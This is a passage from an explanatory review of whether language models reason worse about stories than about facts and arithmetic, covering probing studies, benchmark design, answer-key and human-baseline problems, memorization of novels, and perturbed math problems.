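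The large drops in story completion are still ambiguous. The test takes the ending to which the model assigns the higher probability as its answer, and removing the features had already made story-like text harder to predict. The models may have become worse at predicting the prose of stories rather than at reasoning about the plot. The narrative questions are less open to this objection because the model picks a lettered option, and there the extra drop was only about 3 points for Gemma and 2 for Llama.

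Story completion in Russian, Chinese and Hindi also got worse in Gemma, but not clearly in Llama, and tests of false or unsupported answers showed no consistent pattern. Removing the character features disrupted the sequence of events more than removing the event features did. Many of the features seem to respond to punctuation and sentence endings, so they may partly detect a style of writing. These experiments don't test whether the models represent a theme or a motive.

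### From readable information to behavior

Probe results from larger and newer models also call for caution. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. At the end of each event, a probe predicted what kind of event would come next, such as a change in a relationship. The probes could predict several events ahead, but beyond the next event they did not reliably outperform programs that saw only the text so far.

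The researchers then pushed the models' internal states in the direction that a probe associated with changes in relationships. In OLMo 3.1, this raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and pushing the opposite way lowered it by 24. In Gemma 4, where probes predicted the events just as well, pushing either way lowered the share and often made the stories degenerate. So even when a probe predicts an event well, pushing the model's state in the probe's direction may not control how often the event occurs.

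For false beliefs, researchers have traced more of the path from representation to answer. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, gave models versions of the Sally-Anne test, in which Alice doesn't know that an object has moved. They also gave them two types of problem with the same structure but no beliefs. In one, a photograph shows where the object used to be. In the other, written in Python, a copy of a list keeps an old value after the original changes.

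The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time from one prompt into another and measured how much the answer shifted. In Qwen2.5-14B, mostly the same heads mattered for all three kinds of problem. When they adjusted these heads using a pattern taken from the photograph problems, answers about Alice's belief shifted slightly more than with the pattern from the belief problems. The pattern from the code problems had about three-quarters of that effect, but on code problems, the belief pattern had only about a third of the code pattern's effect.

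So this model tracks a character's false belief at least partly through a general mechanism for detecting outdated records, which also works on computer code. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has a mechanism just for beliefs.

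## How much of the gap comes from the way it is measured?

Nobody knows yet how much of the gap between factual and narrative reasoning comes from the tests, because hardly any study changes only the kind of question and keeps the rest the same. A typical comparison sets a school arithmetic problem against a question about a film or a novel, and the two also differ in length, answer format and difficulty for people.

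NoCha, the test built on recent novels, includes one of the closest attempts to control for measurement. Karpinska and colleagues used the same books and format to compare claims that can be checked against one sentence with claims that depend on the whole book, and models did worse on the whole-book claims. But all the claims were about stories, so the test can't compare narrative reasoning with arithmetic, commonsense or logic. The human score also combines both kinds of claim, so we can't tell whether people found the whole-book claims harder too.

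### A matched comparison

A better test would ask different kinds of question about one short text, such as this one:

> Marta baked 12 loaves every morning and sold them for 2 coins each, except for two that she left on the wall by the mill. Nobody at the mill had spoken to her since the fire. One Monday in March, both loaves were still on the wall at noon. On Tuesday she left three.

| Kind of question | Question | Expected answer |
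|---|---|---|
| Factual, everything stated | If Marta sold all her other loaves, how many coins did she take on Tuesday? | (12 − 3) × 2 = 18 |
| Factual, with a missing premise | On Tuesday, which was staler, Monday's bread or Tuesday's? | Monday's |
| Narrative | Why did Marta leave three loaves on Tuesday? | She was trying harder to make peace |

Every question would have four options. For the last one, the wrong options might be that she had bread she couldn't sell, that she was feeding the birds, and that she wanted the mill's business. The test makers would try the questions on a large group of people and adjust them until each kind was equally hard, with about 80% of people choosing the expected answer. For example, they could add steps to make the sum harder.

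| How models compare with people | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Level on both factual kinds, worse on motives | A weakness with stories that length, format and overall difficulty don't explain |
| Worse on motives and missing premises, level on sums | Trouble supplying what a text leaves out, whether or not it is a story |
| Equally worse on all three | A general problem with these texts or this format |
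| Level on all three | The gap in other tests came from something this one removed, such as length or scoring, or the models have since improved |

The matching would never be perfect, because someone who thinks Marta wanted the mill as a customer may have a reasonable alternative reading, while someone who gets the sum wrong has made a mistake. The researchers would therefore need to report how many people chose each answer, not just the expected one.

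They would also need many more stories. If models scored 80% on one kind of question and 70% on another, a test would need about 290 questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Many comparisons in this field use far fewer. For instance, Inani and colleagues used story analogies that came from 18 problems.

### Which narrative skills have tests

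Even a well-matched test would cover only some of what readers do. In NarraBench, Hamilton and colleagues drew on literary theory to list 50 narrative tasks, then searched for benchmarks that tested them. They found 78 candidates, but only 39 had data available to other researchers. They estimate that these cover about 27% of the list.

The tasks fall under four headings, and most of the benchmarks they matched to the list belong to just one of them.

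| Heading | What it covers | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Characters, events, plot and setting | What is the central conflict? | 19 |
| Narration | Who tells the story, through whose eyes and in what style | From whose point of view do we see events? | 2 |
| Discourse | The order and pace in which the story gives out information | Does the story hold back the cause of an event? | 5 |
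| Situatedness | The author, the medium and the purpose of the telling | What is the author's intent? | 5 |

Hamilton and colleagues found no benchmark for style, which includes allusion and figurative language, and none for a reader's curiosity or surprise. They also found none for events, although researchers had labeled several collections of texts that could be made into one. So the claim that models are weak at narrative rests mostly on questions about what happens in a story. Models might be better or worse at noticing how the author tells it.

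The 27% is a rough figure. It depends on how closely the labels Hamilton and colleagues gave each benchmark matched those on their list. They also acknowledge that nobody has established how much each task matters to understanding a story. Counting only open data also penalizes tests like NoCha, whose makers keep most of the data private.

Hamilton and colleagues' own trial run points to another possible measurement problem. On one test of the order of events, Llama-3 8B scored 59.5%, while GPT-OSS 20B, a larger and newer model, scored 0.0%. On a test of emotions, GPT-OSS scored 100%. The researchers take these results as a sign that performance is uneven across models and skills, but scores of exactly 0 and 100 could equally mean that the scoring program misread the model's answers.

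### When one answer key meets several good answers

Hamilton and colleagues' main criticism is that tests treat interpretation as though it had one right result. Of the 50 tasks on their list, they label 20 as having a single correct answer, 11 as having answers that cluster around a common view, and 19 as having a range of acceptable answers. Yet all but two of the benchmarks they examined scored models against fixed answers.

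This matters most when a reader has to list several things, such as a story's themes. Suppose a story supports eight themes, but the answer key lists only four. A model and a person each name six valid themes. The person shares the key writer's background and names all four themes on the key, while the model names three of them.

| Reader | Sound themes named | On the key | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
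|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 of 6 | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Model | 6 of 6 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.60 |

With a complete key, both would have a precision of 1.00, a recall of 6/8 = 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the key. More generally, if a key lists a share *c* of the correct answers, and a reader is as likely to name an unlisted one as a listed one, then

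Measured precision = true precision × *c*

For the model, this is 1.00 × 0.5 = 0.50. The volunteers' trope lists probably have the same fault.

Fixed answers can also make models look better than they are. Suppose that 60% of readers think Marta wants peace, 30% think she wants the mill's custom and 10% think she is feeding the birds. If the majority view is marked as correct, readers would score 60% on average. A model that always guessed the most popular answer would score 100%, even if it couldn't explain why anyone would choose a different one.

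None of this can account for the low scores on NoCha, where readers nearly always agreed on the answers.

### Who the human readers were

The measured gap between models and people also depends on who is tested and under what conditions, and benchmark reports often give few of these details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. It found that 49 gave a human baseline and only one of those stated a time limit. The audit didn't cover tests of stories, but the human baselines in the story tests described so far vary just as widely.

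| Test | People behind the human score | Had they read the whole text? |
|---|---|---|
| NoCha (claims about new novels) | One new reader for each of six books | Yes |
| PRELUDE (invented backstories) | Three readers, 100 cases | Yes, and they could consult it |
| Thai and Iyyer's missing quotations | One expert, who was also one of the researchers | Yes |
| CharToM (characters in classic novels) | Eight graduate students | Some of the books |
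| FlawedFictions (plot holes) | Nine English undergraduates | Yes |
| MORABLES (morals of fables) | No human score | – |

In CharToM, students clearly beat GPT-4o only on novels they had read. GPT-4o could therefore look weaker than people or level with them, depending on which books the researchers gave to which students.

Agreement between readers limits how high any score can meaningfully go. Researchers often measure it on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. NoCha's readers reached 0.96. Yu and colleagues report 0.78 for the annotators who labeled PRELUDE's backstories. If that figure applies to the yes-or-no verdict on whether a backstory fits, the annotators agreed about 89% of the time. A model with a perfect score would agree with the answer key more often than the annotators agreed with each other.

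Yu and colleagues reached this level of agreement partly by ruling out some interpretations. In trials, annotators who noticed a contradiction sometimes imagined an unseen event that would explain it away, so the researchers told them to assume that nothing happened between the backstory and the novel, and to treat what characters say as true unless the book later exposes a lie. These rules are sensible for a test, but a critic who suspects a character of lying would get some of the answers wrong. Most of the mistakes people made on the final test, though, were simple oversights caused by tiredness or forgetting.

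The selection of tests may also exaggerate the gap. Yu and colleagues say a good benchmark should show a significant gap between people and machines, because low human scores usually mean poor labels or subjective questions. This helps find models' weaknesses, but if other researchers think the same way, they will tend to drop or never publish tests on which models do as well as people, and the published tests will overstate how far behind models are. Factual tests are selected in a similar way. Kelly and colleagues, for example, kept only elementary questions that at least one model had got wrong.

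### Books that models have memorized

Contamination can distort the comparison in either direction. If a model has memorized a novel, its narrative score will be too high and the gap will look too small. Memorizing arithmetic problems has the opposite effect.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how much of 13 books they could get four widely used models to reproduce nearly word for word. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. But for most combinations of model and book, they recovered 10% or less, and they recovered none of a novel published in July 2025, after the models were trained.

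These figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorized, because the researchers used different settings for each model. They also mostly chose books that another model had memorized heavily in an earlier study, so an ordinary novel would probably yield less memorized text. Testing models on classics is a problem because a model may have memorized almost all of one book in the test and hardly any of another.

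A model can know a story even when its figure is low. When GPT-4.1 failed to reproduce *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote its own version of the opening, in which the same character dies fighting the same monsters as in the book. Knowing this much is enough to answer many questions about the plot, so changing the characters' names, as Gupta did with detective stories, gives only partial protection.

A high figure also doesn't mean that a model can interpret the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found only 37% of the missing quotations in Thai and Iyyer's test, which included *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

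New novels are the best protection, but it doesn't last. Yu and colleagues point out that newer models will inevitably become familiar with the books in NoCha. A high score from a late-2026 model would therefore mean less than the same score did in 2024.

### Altered arithmetic problems

Models also looked weaker at arithmetic when researchers changed familiar problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models on 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, and on 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. For 21 of the models, the score on the original problems was unusually high compared with the scores on the new versions. The researchers suggest this could be because some of the original problems were in the training data. GPT-4o's score barely dropped.

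Adding an irrelevant detail lowered scores much more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

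Later work weakens that conclusion. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the test of changed names and numbers on 20 of the original open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions of the questions tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. Once the researchers allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

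*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a new test of irrelevant details, run in March 2026. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 similar ones. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the detail added to each problem was irrelevant, and accepted only 117. It rejected, for example, a note that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which could well change the total. Models' scores fell about as much as in 2024 on the full set, but by no more than two points on the 117 accepted problems, a drop indistinguishable from zero.

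The models tested included the same version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, so its better result on the 117 problems can't come from progress in AI. The result suggests that many of the supposed reasoning failures were reasonable responses to ambiguous questions. In a story, a detail like the five small kiwis would normally matter, but a model that treats such a detail as relevant in an arithmetic problem will get the answer wrong.

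But the filtering may have removed too much. A model classified details as relevant or irrelevant, so it may have rejected some as ambiguous because they would have misled it too. Claude Opus, which also classified the problems, kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, so the two models often differed on what counts as irrelevant.

Newer models mostly cope well with altered problems.

- Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 97.9% on original GSM8K problems and 96.6% on versions with new names and numbers.
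- *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 problems. Distracting context caused a collapse only in GPT-4o mini, and not in newer models such as o4-mini.
- *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) used much harder competition problems and altered them in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open models lost far more, and some scored zero on certain kinds of altered text.

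Contamination and fragile reasoning probably made some models look better at arithmetic in 2024 than they were, and so exaggerated the gap between arithmetic and narrative reasoning. These problems can explain very little of any gap that remains for the leading models of 2026.

### Results from old models

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* was partly a response to people who were still sharing the 2024 results as though they described current models. Results on stories can easily be misused in the same way. GPT-4's F1 of 27.1 on film tropes predates reasoning models, so comparing it with GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on research mathematics would mix the difference between stories and mathematics with three years of progress. A fair comparison uses the same model for both tasks. In 2023, that would have meant comparing GPT-4's trope score with its own performance in mathematics, which was also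 much weaker than that of today's models.

Models can also improve quickly on stories, as they did in the *Watson & Holmes* detective game in 2025. But old weaknesses can persist. In August 2026, current models still mostly overlooked the crutch on the wrong side in Zou and Xu's mystery.

Repeating an old test with both the original model and a newer one, using the same prompts and scoring, would show how much of the gap comes from measurement. If only the newer model improves, the original result reflected a real weakness that developers have since reduced. If both score higher after the answer key is corrected, as GPT-4o did on the filtered sums, errors in the test caused part of the original low score. Nobody appears to have done this for the trope test.
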